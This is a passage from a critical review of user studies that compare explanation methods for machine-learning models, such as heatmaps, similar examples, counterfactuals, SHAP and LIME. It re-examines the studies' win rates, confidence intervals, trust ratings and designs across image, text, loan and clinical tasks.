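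The table gives the percentage of each method's comparisons in which participants chose it (its win rate), with the reported 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Data | Similar examples | Grad-CAM++ | LIME | Saliency maps | Anchors | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 89.6 ± 2.6 | 50.8 ± 4.5 | 47.7 ± 4.5 | 39.4 ± 4.3 | 38.9 ± 4.3 | 33.7 ± 4.3 |
| Text | 43.7 ± 3.9 | – | 70.4 ± 3.6 | – | 25.8 ± 3.5 | 59.9 ± 3.8 |
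| Audio | 70.9 ± 4.7 | 48.1 ± 5.3 | – | 46.1 ± 5.1 | – | 34.7 ± 4.8 |
| Heart traces | 84.8 ± 2.5 | 42.0 ± 3.5 | – | 40.4 ± 3.5 | – | 32.8 ± 3.3 |

### How to read the win rates

Each comparison has one win and one loss, and each method was compared with the others equally often. The win rates in a row must therefore average 50 per cent, which they do, apart from rounding.

A method's win rate therefore depends on its opponents. Grad-CAM++ looks mediocre on images at 50.8 per cent, but a fifth of its comparisons were against similar examples, which lost only 10.4 per cent of the time. If the other five methods did equally badly against examples, then the win rate b of Grad-CAM++ against the remaining four satisfies

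$$50.8 = \tfrac{1}{5}\times 10.4 + \tfrac{4}{5}\,b$$

so b is about 61 per cent. The same sum gives about 47 per cent for plain saliency maps. People who had to choose among attributions would probably have picked Grad-CAM++ fairly often.

Comparing a method's win rates across kinds of data is also risky. SHAP's win rate was much higher on text (59.9 per cent) than on images (33.7 per cent), but on text it was compared with only three other methods, and Jeyakumar and colleagues used a different version of SHAP. LIME's success on text doesn't show that people prefer it to saliency maps or Grad-CAM++ for text, because the text study included neither.

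The confidence intervals are probably too narrow. For n independent answers and a win rate p, the half-width of the interval is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The intervals in the table apparently treat all the answers in the study as independent, even though each person gave about eleven. For Grad-CAM++ on images, a half-width of 4.5 points implies about 474 comparisons. Adding up the equivalent estimates for every entry in the table, then halving the total because each comparison involves two methods, gives about 4,970, which is the number of answers in the whole study.

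Correlation between a person's answers matters more for some results than for others. In the image study, each participant answered 15 questions, and each method appeared in about five of them. If the correlation is 0.2, the correction from the previous section widens the interval for similar examples from ±2.6 to ±3.5. Even if every participant had given the same answer all five times, the interval would be only ±5.8. The preference for examples on images is therefore secure, and so is the one on heart traces. LIME's lead over SHAP on text is less certain, because a correlation of 0.2 would make their intervals touch.

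### Why people chose the examples

Jeyakumar and colleagues think participants liked heatmaps less partly because some highlighted parts of the input that people would not expect to matter. For example, if a network recognises aeroplanes largely by the sky around them, a faithful heatmap would highlight the sky, but a person expects it to highlight the plane. They describe heatmaps of this kind, as well as ones that marked silence in a speech recording or the flat parts of a heart trace.

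The most similar training example would probably be another aeroplane in the sky, which looks reasonable but doesn't show that the network relied on the background. A participant who prefers this example to the heatmap has passed over the explanation that reveals the network's weakness.

The heatmap could also be wrong. It might highlight a silent stretch of a recording because the network uses background noise, or because a method designed for images works badly on sound. Participants could not tell which, and nobody else can tell from their votes.

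In the published NeurIPS reviews of Jeyakumar and colleagues' paper, one of the four reviewers raised the aeroplane problem. The reviewer thought that the study measured "which explanation approach provides explanations humans agree with the most, on average" and not the quality of the explanations. They preferred a task in which participants use an explanation to guess whether the network is right, with a control group that sees no explanation. They also pointed out that people's preferences may depend on whether they agree with the prediction, which the win rates don't take into account.

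Another reviewer objected that the study did not define "better". One participant might choose the explanation that is easier to understand, and another the one that makes the prediction seem more justified. This reviewer also wanted participants to have a practice period. Practice would probably have helped participants most with the heatmaps, since a lay person may never have seen one, whereas anyone can see that two photographs of ships are alike.

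A third reviewer asked whether people would have liked SHAP more at a higher resolution, or the heatmaps more in different colours, and questioned the use of lay people to judge explanations of heart traces. Lay people can see that two traces have a similar shape, but it takes considerable medical knowledge to judge whether the highlighted part of a trace is the part that matters for a diagnosis. This difference may partly explain the 84.8 per cent preference for examples, and cardiologists might choose differently.

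The chair who recommended accepting the paper by Jeyakumar and colleagues noted the objection that evaluating explanations is an ill-posed problem, but agreed with the three reviewers that the study was worthwhile as a first step. The paper warns against concluding that any method is inherently superior, and presents its results as evidence of what appeals to people who may know nothing about machine learning. The study is convincing evidence of this for images and heart traces, where the preference is far too large to be explained by sampling error. It does not show that similar examples give people a more accurate idea of what the network computes.

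The results for text also suggest that how much people like examples depends on the quality of the examples. In the photograph, sound and heart studies, the nearest training cases usually resembled the input closely, often down to the position of the object or the background noise, but the nearest tweets could seem unrelated to the input. In the paper's illustration, the input is a tweet about cooking with a stepfather, and the three examples are about jogging with a mother, shopping with a friend and a glee club party. LIME marked individual words as positive or negative, and its marks usually agreed with human intuition, although it sometimes assigned a sentiment to words like "at" or "with". Anchors explained the stepfather tweet with the single word "with", which may help explain its win rate of 25.8 per cent.

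Side-by-side comparisons do not reveal some defects. LIME and Anchors can produce different explanations when a developer runs them twice on the same input, but a participant who sees each explanation once cannot notice this. Explanations that use similar examples can also expose personal data, which participants had no reason to consider. A bank that explained a refusal with the nearest training case would be showing one customer another customer's finances. Jeyakumar and colleagues warn developers about this and suggest anonymising the examples, but they did not test how that would affect the quality of the explanations.

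### Counterfactuals and causal explanations in smart homes

Jeyakumar and colleagues did not include counterfactuals. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) compared counterfactuals with causal explanations, which give the reasons for what happened, in illustrated scenes from a smart home and an office. The lights, blinds and speakers in these scenes followed fixed rules that people had written, not a learned model.

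Seventeen people recruited through personal contacts went through six scenes in which a device did something puzzling. For each scene, they ranked three slips of paper: one with a causal explanation, one with a counterfactual explanation and one with no explanation. The researchers told them all the explanations were true.

Participants had no clear favourite. They ranked the causal explanation first slightly more often than the counterfactual, but they also ranked it last more often. Having no explanation was generally the least popular option.

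Participants then rated the language and content of each type of explanation. Causal explanations scored much higher on language, averaging 4.24 against 2.94 for counterfactuals. Counterfactuals scored slightly higher on content, averaging 3.65 against 3.53. Trapp and colleagues conclude that people often find the information in counterfactuals more valuable, but the difference in content scores is too small to support this. Across the 17 participants, the totals were about 62 and 60 points, so a one-point change in two people's ratings could erase the difference.

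The large difference in language may be due more to the wording than to counterfactuals themselves. The program filled in a fixed template, and one explanation reads "The blinds would be rolled down completely if the plant lights were not off." Most people would say "if the plant lights had been on", which is easier to follow. Trapp and colleagues suggest using large language models to improve the wording.

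The amount of information also varied. In one scene, the causal explanation was that a door was locked because it was before 8:30 a.m., and the counterfactual was that it would be open if it were not before 8:30, so both contained the same fact. In another, a speaker stayed off. The causal explanation was that no rule had been executed, which is nearly useless, while the counterfactual was that the speaker would have been on if there had been no meeting. People who preferred the counterfactual in this scene were choosing a much more informative explanation.

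Participants preferred causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactuals when they wanted to change what the device was doing, especially if the counterfactual named something they could do. This is plausible, since people in a hurry may not want to work through a hypothetical. But the two scenes where causal explanations did best were apparently shown first, so participants may also have become used to the counterfactual wording over time.

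### Explanations with an added reason

An "even if" explanation, or semi-factual, describes a change that would not alter the prediction. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) gives the example of Mark, who has a credit score of 550 and gets a loan of $20,000. The bank could tell him that he would have been accepted even if he had asked for $65,000. An elaborated version adds that his credit score makes the larger loan possible.

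To produce an elaborated explanation, the program does the following:

1. It searches for the largest change to one feature, here the loan amount, that leaves the prediction the same. The other features should stay close to their original values, and the changed case should be a realistic one.
2. It moves in small steps from the original case to the changed one and calculates how much each feature contributes to the prediction at each step.
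3. It looks for a case in which the changed feature contributes less and less. As Mark's loan grows, for example, the amount does less to support acceptance.
4. It names the other feature whose contribution rises most over the same steps. In Mark's case, this is his credit score, even though the score itself has not changed.

Aryal and Keane found this seesaw pattern in 89 per cent of a sample of about 10,000 good semi-factuals from existing methods. In their user tests, people preferred the elaborated explanations to the plain ones. This is not very surprising, because the elaborated version adds an answer to the obvious next question. The preference alone doesn't show that people care whether the reason is correct. Mark might have been just as pleased to read that he could borrow more because of his age or income, and he could not have known that this was false.

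### Cleaner saliency maps from differently trained models

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, used both plain gradients and Integrated Gradients to compute saliency maps for each of three networks with different training. Most comparisons instead keep the model the same and vary the explanation method.

The first network had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, in which it learned to correctly classify training images that had been altered slightly to increase its error as much as possible. The third had adversarial training and an extra step that slightly blurred its internal feature maps, which suppressed abrupt changes between neighbouring cells. In the paper's illustrations, the first network's explanation maps are noisy and diffuse. The second's concentrate on fewer pixels but can lose parts of the object, and the third's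 are sparse and coherent.

The 65 participants in one study found the third network's maps more sufficient and more trustworthy. But a viewer who trusted that network's predictions because its maps were cleaner would be trusting the less accurate classifier, at least on unaltered images. It classified 66.6 per cent of the ImageNette photographs correctly, compared with 96.3 per cent for the ordinary network. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, which Jeyakumar and colleagues also used, it classified 80.8 per cent correctly, compared with 90.9 per cent for the ordinary network.

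The third network is better at classifying images that someone has altered to fool it. On CIFAR-10, it classified 53.9 per cent of such images correctly, compared with 4.8 per cent for the ordinary network. Its maps also change less when the researchers add random noise to an image. But by another measure, which compares changes in the map with changes in the network's output, the ordinary network had the most stable maps on all three datasets that Bhusal and colleagues tested. People looking at a finished map can see whether it is tidy and resembles the object, but not how stable it is or how well the network handles altered images.

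### Whether people prefer the closest counterfactual

The usual search for the closest counterfactual assumes that a smaller change makes a better explanation. Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this assumption with imaginary loan applications that had five features: income, credit score, type of employment, education and the amount requested. They used a decision tree, a model that makes a series of simple checks on the features, which made it easy to find several counterfactuals for each rejected application.

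They measured distance in two ways. The plain version divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and adds up the results. The weighted version also multiplies each term by a weight $w_i$ for how hard the feature is to change:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_i \frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\text{range}_i}, \qquad d_w(x, x') = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{\text{range}_i}$$

In a pilot study, 20 crowd workers each saw 20 refused applications, with two counterfactuals for each, and chose the more acceptable one. They chose the one with the smaller plain distance in 63.81 per cent of cases. Random choice would give 50 per cent, so plain distance was a poor guide to their choices. The number of changed features was a slightly better guide, as workers chose the counterfactual that changed fewer features in about 69 per cent of cases.

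Choudhury and colleagues only used pairs on which the two measures disagreed, with weights they had chosen, so the 63.81 per cent does not estimate how often people prefer the closest counterfactual in general. If one option had been closer by both measures, participants might have chosen it much more often. The study also had only 20 participants. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.2, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points.

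In the pilot, the researchers' own weights were worse than no weights, since participants chose the option with the smaller weighted distance only about 36 per cent of the time. The reasons participants gave explain why. One participant would rather move from a private employer to a government job than borrow less, although the researchers had assumed that borrowing less was the easier change. Others chose an option they did not much like because the alternative required an unrealistic change.

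### Individual preferences and the majority's

Participants in the pilot also disagreed with each other about how easy the features are to change. One ranked credit score as the second easiest of the five and another ranked it as the hardest, so no single set of weights can suit both.

Choudhury and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 41 people, each of whom took part in two interviews of about an hour. In the first, participants chose between two counterfactuals in 25 imaginary refusals. From these choices, the researchers estimated how willing each person was to change each feature, using the Bradley–Terry model. This model gives every feature i a strength $\beta_i$ and assumes that the probability of preferring a change in i to a change in j is

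$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}}$$

A feature that a person is happy to change gets a high strength and therefore a low weight, $w_i = -\beta_i$.

In the second interview, participants saw 15 new refusals, each with two counterfactuals. One had the smaller plain distance, and the other had the smaller distance by that participant's own weights. Participants chose the one based on their own weights 80.2 per cent of the time, and only two of the 41 chose it in less than half of the cases. This is better evidence than the pilot because the researchers estimated the weights in one interview and tested them in another.

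The loan applicant from earlier in the report could cross the decision boundary by cutting her debt by about £3,300 or by raising her income by £5,000. The first change is smaller by plain distance, but she may find the second much more useful if she is about to start a better-paid job. Both counterfactuals are true of the model, so letting her choose between them doesn't risk misleading her about it. When people choose between a heatmap and a similar photograph, by contrast, the more appealing explanation may be the less informative one. However, Choudhury and colleagues asked participants which change they would be more willing to make, and a person can answer that without understanding how the bank's model works.

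Participants rejected some changes regardless of how they were weighted. One participant would not choose a counterfactual with a credit score above 780, because getting there would take years of on-time payments. Another could not imagine an income rise of more than 20 per cent without changing jobs. Participants showed no preference for round numbers, choosing an exact income such as $5,257.29 about as often as a rounded one such as $5,500.

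Choudhury and colleagues combined the limits and the personal weights into a model of how people choose. The model first removes any counterfactual that exceeds one of the person's limits, then picks the closest of the rest by that person's weights. It predicted 27 of 32 choices (84.4 per cent), but they acknowledge that this is a small number of cases and that the choices come from the same interviews that suggested the model.

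Preferences also varied between participants in the smart-home study. Before the first scene, Trapp and colleagues asked participants whether they generally preferred short or detailed explanations, and whether they preferred reasons or solutions. Those who preferred short explanations and solutions tended to rank counterfactuals first, while those who preferred detail and reasons strongly favoured causal explanations. The average over both groups shows no clear favourite, even though many participants had one.

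An average can hide the same thing in the study by Jeyakumar and colleagues. LIME's win rate of 70.4 per cent on text could mean that everyone chose it about seven times in ten, or that about 70 per cent of people always chose it and the rest never did. In the second case, a company that gave all its users LIME would be giving nearly a third of them an explanation they consistently like less than the alternatives. For images, any such minority would be much smaller, because at most about one person in ten could have rejected the similar examples every time. Jeyakumar and colleagues released the individual responses, so other researchers could check how far people disagreed.

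## Studies in which lay participants rate the explanations they used

Mertes and colleagues tested their edited X-rays on 118 people from a crowdworking site, only eight of whom had any experience of health care. Each person worked with one type of explanation and rated it afterwards, whereas the crowd workers in the study by Jeyakumar and colleagues compared two explanations of the same prediction. One group saw counterfactual X-rays, another saw LRP heatmaps, and a third saw the five regions of the X-ray that LIME scored as most important.

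Each participant went through 12 X-rays, using a slider to blend the original image into the explanation. Participants first gave their own diagnosis, because people in a pilot study had often assumed that the classifier reasoned as they did. They then predicted the classifier's output and learned what it was. The classifier was right on 91.7 per cent of its test images, but Mertes and colleagues chose six X-rays that it had classified correctly and six that it had misclassified. A participant who diagnosed all 12 correctly and assumed that the classifier agreed would therefore have predicted only half of its outputs correctly.

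Afterwards, participants filled in Hoffman and colleagues' Explanation Satisfaction Scale and rated two statements from Körber's trust questionnaire, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the AI system". They also rated their confidence that they could detect pneumonia with such explanations in future.

The counterfactual group did better on nearly every measure. The table gives its advantage as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

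| Measure | Advantage over LRP heatmaps | Advantage over LIME regions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's output | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what the classifier looks for | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Stated trust | 0.58 | Not significant |
| Confidence in own predictions | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Confidence about detecting pneumonia in future | 0.78 | 0.66 |

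If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.70 means that the average person who saw counterfactuals was more satisfied than about 76 per cent of the people who saw heatmaps. The extra confidence appeared only in predictions that participants got right. People who saw counterfactuals also reported feeling less angry and more relaxed than people who saw LRP heatmaps.

### Why an edited X-ray may help a lay person

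Pneumonia shows up on an X-ray as cloudy areas in the lungs. Because clear lungs in the same places are a sign of health, a heatmap can mark much the same spot whether or not the classifier detects pneumonia. A doctor might check whether the marked spot is cloudy, but a lay person may not know that cloudiness matters. The edited X-ray shows the cloudiness appear or disappear, so the viewer does not have to work out why the region matters.

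Participants' descriptions of the classifier fit this account. People who had used heatmaps or LIME regions often wrote that the classifier focused on particular organs or places, such as the abdomen, spine or armpits, without mentioning cloudiness.

However, the scoring of these descriptions is open to question. Mertes and colleagues awarded points for mentioning cloudiness or clarity because those features defined the two classes in the training data, but the classifier may have used other features too. If it had also learned to use something near the armpits, a participant who noticed this on a heatmap would have received no points for a correct observation. The edited X-rays could show clouding even if the classifier relied partly on something else.

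The very large advantage in predicting outputs probably also has a simpler cause. A counterfactual always moves the image towards the other class. If the lungs get clearer as the participant moves the slider, the classifier must have predicted "pneumonia", and if they cloud over, it must have predicted "healthy". Anyone who notices this can work out nearly every output without knowing why the classifier produced it. The heatmaps didn't provide this cue. Mertes and colleagues had also removed the parts of the LRP and LIME explanations that counted against the prediction, because pilot participants found them highly confusing. This made the maps simpler but removed information about the balance of evidence.

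The trust result for LIME is unclear. The published comparison gives t = −0.29 and p = 0.07, which cannot both be right, because a t so close to zero would give a much larger p. Mertes and colleagues conclude that the LIME group trusted the classifier about as much as the counterfactual group did, but the LIME group's trust may have been noticeably lower. They suspect that this trust was unjustified, since the LIME group was much worse at predicting the outputs. But no group had much basis for its trust, because the feedback gave the classifier's output and not the patient's true condition, so participants could not know that half of the outputs were wrong.

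Mertes and colleagues tested their own method and chose a task on which they expected heatmaps to struggle. They acknowledge that their method's advantage may depend on texture and might not carry over to tasks where an object's position matters, and that experts might find the edits exaggerated. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the heatmaps helped a little, did nothing or did harm.

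### Ratings of seven kinds of explanation and none

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, asked 286 Mechanical Turk workers to answer commonsense questions about imaginary people, with suggestions from a virtual agent. Each participant saw one of seven kinds of explanation, or none. The agent suggested the wrong answer to five of the 14 main questions, and participants learned the right answer after each question.

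At the end, participants rated 30 statements, such as "I understood the agent's reasoning" and "The explanations were useful", from 1 to 7. The total (30 to 210) mostly measures perceived understanding and usefulness. Participants also filled in Jian's trust scale.

| What participants saw with each suggestion | Average explainability rating | Average stated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 | 64.7 |
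| Three similar cases | 172 | 66.2 |
| Sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 | 63.5 |
| Scores for each feature | 167 | 61.8 |
| Share of experts who chose each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| Decision tree | 164 | 61.0 |
| No explanation | 158 | 63.1 |
| Probability of each answer | 145 | 61.3 |

Counterfactuals had the highest average rating and were the only type people rated significantly above no explanation (d = 0.70). Their lead over similar cases and feature scores was not significant, but with about 36 people in each group, the study could not reliably detect differences of that size. The clearest result is that the probabilities scored lowest, significantly below every kind of explanation.

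Participants rated the share of experts who chose each answer 21 points higher than a table of probabilities. Both are sets of percentages, but participants read the experts' choices in a sentence, so wording may explain part of the difference. A sentence does not always help, since naming the top feature in a sentence was rated almost the same as listing scores for all the features.

The group without explanations averaged 158 points on the questionnaire, or 5.3 per statement. This is well above the midpoint of 4, even though many of the statements are about explanations that these participants never saw. They were probably rating the suggestions, the agent or the ease of the task. If so, some of the 177 points for counterfactuals reflect the same things.

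Silva and colleagues fixed the suggestions in advance and wrote the explanations by hand. When a suggestion was wrong, they wrote an explanation that supported the wrong answer. Their results show how people respond to clear, well-written explanations of each type, but no model produced the suggestions, so the explanations could not be judged on how accurately they described one.

### What examples do to the ratings

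The similar cases in that study were earlier questions with their answers. Examples can also come from classes that the model did not choose. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, showed two kinds of examples to 1,150 users of QuickDraw, an online game in which a neural network tries to recognise the player's drawing. Normative examples show what drawings of a class usually look like. Comparative examples are similar-looking drawings from other classes.

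Suppose the network fails to recognise a player's drawing of a cat. Typical cats from the training data might have whiskers, which hers lacks, so she learns which features the network associates with cats. Comparative examples, such as drawings of bears and rabbits that resemble hers, show what the network might have misclassified her cat as. They come closer to explaining the error, but they may also make the network look less capable. A low rating for comparative examples could therefore mean that they revealed a real weakness.

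*Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) describes two experiments, with 349 participants in total, on a neural network that classified handwritten digits. When participants saw similar training cases as an explanation, they judged the network's misclassifications to be more correct. If a network reads an untidy 9 as a 4, a few untidy 4s from the training data make the mistake understandable, and a viewer may then doubt that it was a mistake. This is a serious drawback if the viewer has to decide whether to accept the output. Participants' trust in the classifier fell when its error rate rose above about 4 per cent.

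### Counterfactuals for loan applications

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, got a worse result for counterfactuals. They asked 288 people to accept or refuse loan applications with 11 features each. After eight practice cases with feedback, participants decided on eight more without it. Some had no help, and others saw a model's prediction with its confidence and overall accuracy. Four further groups saw the same information and one of the following:

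- the three most similar applications from the training data, with the differences highlighted;
- a bar chart of SHAP scores;
- a rule produced by Anchors;
- three counterfactual applications, with the changes highlighted.

Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the explanation was easy to understand. The counterfactual group gave significantly lower ratings than the SHAP group (p = 0.015), but no other pair of explanation types differed significantly. The study therefore does not show that counterfactuals are harder to understand than examples or rules.

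Cau and Spano expected SHAP to lead to the most accurate decisions. Because they were testing several hypotheses, they set a significance threshold of 0.01 in advance. SHAP's effect on accuracy was not significant at that threshold (p = 0.035). Counterfactuals raised the odds of a correct decision by about half, but this effect was not significant either (p = 0.0149). Cau and Spano nevertheless conclude that counterfactuals increased accuracy overall.

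They then analysed right and wrong predictions separately, which they had not planned to do. They interpret the results as showing that counterfactuals encouraged people to follow right predictions. But if wrong predictions are the reference category, as seems likely, the coefficients suggest that counterfactuals instead helped people reject wrong predictions. The effect of counterfactuals on accuracy is then 0.87 in log-odds when the model is wrong and 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03, or practically zero, when it is right. An effect of 0.87 multiplies the odds of a right decision by $e^{0.87}$, or about 2.4, so a group that would have rejected 20 per cent of wrong predictions would reject about 37 per cent.

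On this reading, counterfactuals helped people to reject wrong predictions without making them worse at judging right ones. That would be better than making them agree with the model more often. But the result was unplanned and rests on only three wrong predictions in the main test, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The model's stated confidence had a much clearer influence. High confidence multiplied the odds that a participant agreed with the model by about 3.4. Participants accepted most of the wrong predictions, including one high-confidence prediction that they accepted 85.4 per cent of the time.

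If the benefit is real, the explanation that people found harder to understand also helped them most. Comparing a refused application with three altered versions takes effort, which could both lower the understandability rating and improve the decision. But participants in the counterfactual group also rated the tasks as easier when the model was right, so extra effort cannot fully account for these results.

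### The number of features in a counterfactual

Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactuals that change few features because people can grasp them quickly. Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, tested how many features people want. Their 280 participants rated explanations of a credit-risk model that mentioned one, two or three features. Each person saw one type of explanation:

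- a list of reasons ("because X, the prediction is P");
- a counterfactual ("if X had been different, the prediction would have changed");
- a counterfactual with an added "even if" clause.

Across all explanation types, participants rated explanations with two or three features as understandable in more than 80 per cent of answers, compared with fewer than 75 per cent for explanations with one feature. Two features did slightly better than three, which Liedeker and colleagues call a sweet spot.

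There was no such optimum for ordinary counterfactuals, though, which people found about equally understandable with one, two or three features. Lists of reasons became more understandable with each added feature, and only the "even if" version became less so. The average over all three types is therefore a poor guide to any one of them. The detailed results include the "even if" version only with two and three features, so the average for one feature apparently comes from a different mix of explanations.

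Participants were much less satisfied with the amount of detail. Only about 35 per cent found explanations with one feature detailed enough, rising to 50 per cent for two features and 60 per cent for three. A person can understand that the bank would have lent her the money if she had owed less, and still want to know what else counted. Because the study stopped at three features, it can't show how many an ordinary counterfactual could include before people found it confusing.

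### Counterfactuals that people make for themselves

People can also change the input themselves and see what happens. *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with bird photographs. Half of the 24 participants knew machine learning well and half knew birds well, with six people in each of the four combinations, so most were not lay people in the sense of the other studies. The researchers made mock-ups of three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, scores for parts such as "wings", and matching regions from training images.

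Every participant used each kind of explanation in four versions. One was static, one had a slider to hide less important information, and one named or located a part of the bird when the participant pointed at it. The fourth let participants edit the bird through six menus, for example by turning a red wing blue, and showed how the prediction and the explanation changed.

Participants preferred the version with labels to both the static version (p < 0.01) and the editable one (p = 0.02). They also rated the editable version, more than any other, as having too much information. Six menus with two options each gave 64 possible birds, and several parts of the explanation could change at once. In 61 of 72 trials, participants coped by making one change at a time and undoing it before trying the next.

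Half of the 24 participants found the editable version overwhelming, but 20 found it useful for understanding the model's reasoning in general. Some used it to work out what a confusing static explanation meant. Participants had only about two minutes with each explanation, and several wanted more time, so the low preference for it may partly reflect the time limit. Panigrahi and colleagues recommend allowing only one edit at a time and warn that people could keep editing until the explanation matches what they already believe.

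### Why counterfactuals win in one study and lose in another

The two credit studies are useful to compare because both recruited people online and explained decisions about borrowers. In the study by Liedeker and colleagues, about 75 per cent of answers called counterfactuals understandable, and about 70 per cent called lists of reasons understandable. In the study by Cau and Spano, lists of reasons were rated higher than counterfactuals. Since both studies concerned credit, the reversal can't be due to the subject matter, but it might be due to the design of the explanations.

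In both Liedeker and colleagues' study and Cau and Spano's, the explanation that took less work to read did better. Liedeker and colleagues' counterfactual was one sentence about at most three features. Their list of reasons named the important features without showing how much each one mattered. Cau and Spano's counterfactuals were three complete applications in a table, which participants had to compare with the original feature by feature. The competing explanation was a chart with green bars for acceptance and purple bars for refusal, so participants could see at a glance which features mattered and in which direction.

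This also fits the results for images. The edited X-ray is a single picture in which everything changes together when the participant moves a slider, whereas participants shown images of birds had to search through the possible changes themselves. A counterfactual is easier when a person or an algorithm has already found the relevant change, and being an image is evidently not enough to make it easy.

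Familiarity with the subject probably affects how well explanations other than counterfactuals do. Most people know what income and debt are but not what a marked area of a lung means, so a chart of loan features needs much less interpretation than a heatmap of a chest. If so, counterfactuals would have their biggest advantage over attributions on the subjects people know least about. This is consistent with the study by Silva and colleagues, which used everyday questions and found that counterfactuals had only a small and uncertain lead over feature scores.

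The results may also depend on what the counterfactuals were compared with. Mertes and colleagues tested theirs against heatmaps that hid negative evidence, which may have weakened the heatmaps, and Cau and Spano's counterfactuals might have looked better against bars without colours. These reasons for the differing results are plausible but untested, because the studies differ in many ways at once. Showing the same loan counterfactual as a sentence to one group and as a table to another would be a simple way to measure the effect of presentation.

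### Whether explainable systems earn more trust

In the study by Silva and colleagues, people who rated the agent as more explainable also tended to trust it more. The rank correlation was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the two ratings put people in exactly the same order. Explainability ratings correlated much more weakly with the number of questions participants answered correctly (0.15).

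Yet trust, performance and the rate at which people accepted the agent's suggestions did not differ significantly between the types of explanation. The groups were too small to rule out that better explanations increase trust. Counterfactuals scored 0.92 standard deviations higher than probabilities on explainability. If explainability and trust were correlated only because explainability increases trust, that should have raised trust by about 0.56 × 0.92, or half a standard deviation. The difference in trust was 0.37, with a margin of error of roughly 0.46 either way, so the data are compatible with the full half-standard-deviation effect and with no effect.

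Scores on two questionnaires can also correlate without one causing the other. Some people give high ratings to everything, and someone who likes the agent may rate both its trustworthiness and its explanations highly. Participants also filled in the trust questionnaire before the one on explainability, so those who had just said they trusted the agent may have rated its explanations to match. The weak link with performance may have arisen because participants saw a running score, and those who were doing well may have rated the agent more highly for that reason.

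*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies and so can measure the strength of the link between explainability and trust more precisely than a single study can. The added precision doesn't show what causes the link, because people who rate everything highly will push up the correlation in every study that measures both with questionnaires. To find out whether an explanation changes trust, researchers have to assign explanations at random and compare trust between the groups, as Silva and colleagues did, but with many more than 36 people in each.

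## What clinicians say about the explanations they are shown

Nurses and physicians usually have their own view of why a patient is at risk, so they can compare an explanation with it. This makes them better judges of an explanation's medical content than the lay people who rated edited X-rays, most of whom could not have said whether the classifier relied on the right part of a lung. But clinicians may also prefer explanations that match what they already think.

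Brown and colleagues asked 39 nurses and physicians at two American university hospitals to judge explanations from a neural network that predicts clinical deterioration, meaning death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. They had trained the network on 284,302 hospital admissions with 55 features, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. They made five synthetic patients by altering some measurements in real high-risk cases to raise the risk further. A physician on the team checked that these patients looked realistic and high-risk.

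For each patient, participants first read a table of 13 features over time and ranked the five that best showed the patient was at risk. They then saw three explanations, one at a time and in random order: Integrated Gradients scores, a counterfactual and an Anchors rule. After each one, they could change their ranking. They also rated, from −2 to +2, how strongly they agreed that the explanation increased their trust in the predictions, that it increased their understanding of the model, and that they understood the explanation itself. At the end, they filled in a questionnaire about each type of explanation in general.

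| Average agreement (−2 to +2) | Attributions | Counterfactuals | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased trust, case by case | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Increased trust, closing questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Increased understanding of the model, case by case | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Increased understanding of the model, closing questionnaire | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Explanation understood, case by case | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
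| Explanation understood, closing questionnaire | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.82 |

Attributions scored slightly higher than the other types in every row. After adjustment for the order of the explanations, the patient, and the participants' characteristics, their case-by-case lead over each of the other types was 0.17 to 0.23 points. A lead of 0.2 is equivalent to one answer in five being one step higher on the scale.

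All of these case-by-case leads were statistically significant, but none of the closing leads in the table was. The closing results don't contradict the earlier ones. For trust, the adjusted lead grew to 0.24, but it was less certain (p = 0.059) because each person gave one rating per type instead of five.

The closing questionnaire is probably the better guide to how certain the result is. The case-by-case analysis accounts for some participants giving higher ratings overall, but apparently not for differences in how much they like attributions. A nurse who finds scores easy to read will say so for all five patients, and the analysis counts that one preference as five pieces of evidence.

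The written comments were more one-sided than the ratings. Fifteen of the 24 comments on attributions were positive and 5 were negative, while 4 of the 23 comments on counterfactuals were positive and 15 were negative.

### Whether hospitals should put attributions first

Brown and colleagues advise developers to show attributions first and supplement them with counterfactuals or rules. This advice is reasonable for choosing between the three displays they tested, but it has several weaknesses as a general ranking of explanation types.

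The study had no group without explanations, and participants rated whether an explanation increased their trust, a change people find hard to judge in themselves. Some may have agreed simply because an explanation seems like a good thing. The study did not measure whether they would have acted on the alarm.

The network also raised an alarm for every patient, and every patient looked seriously ill. As far as participants could tell, it was always right, so trusting it more was never a mistake. Hospitals also need to know what happens when an alarm is false, and an attribution that made false alarms more convincing would have scored well in this study.

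The displays also differed in how much information they contained. Attributions showed the five highest-scoring features plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule for the same patient, for a total of five to seven. Counterfactuals showed three to five features. The clinicians may have been rating the extra information as well as the type of explanation.

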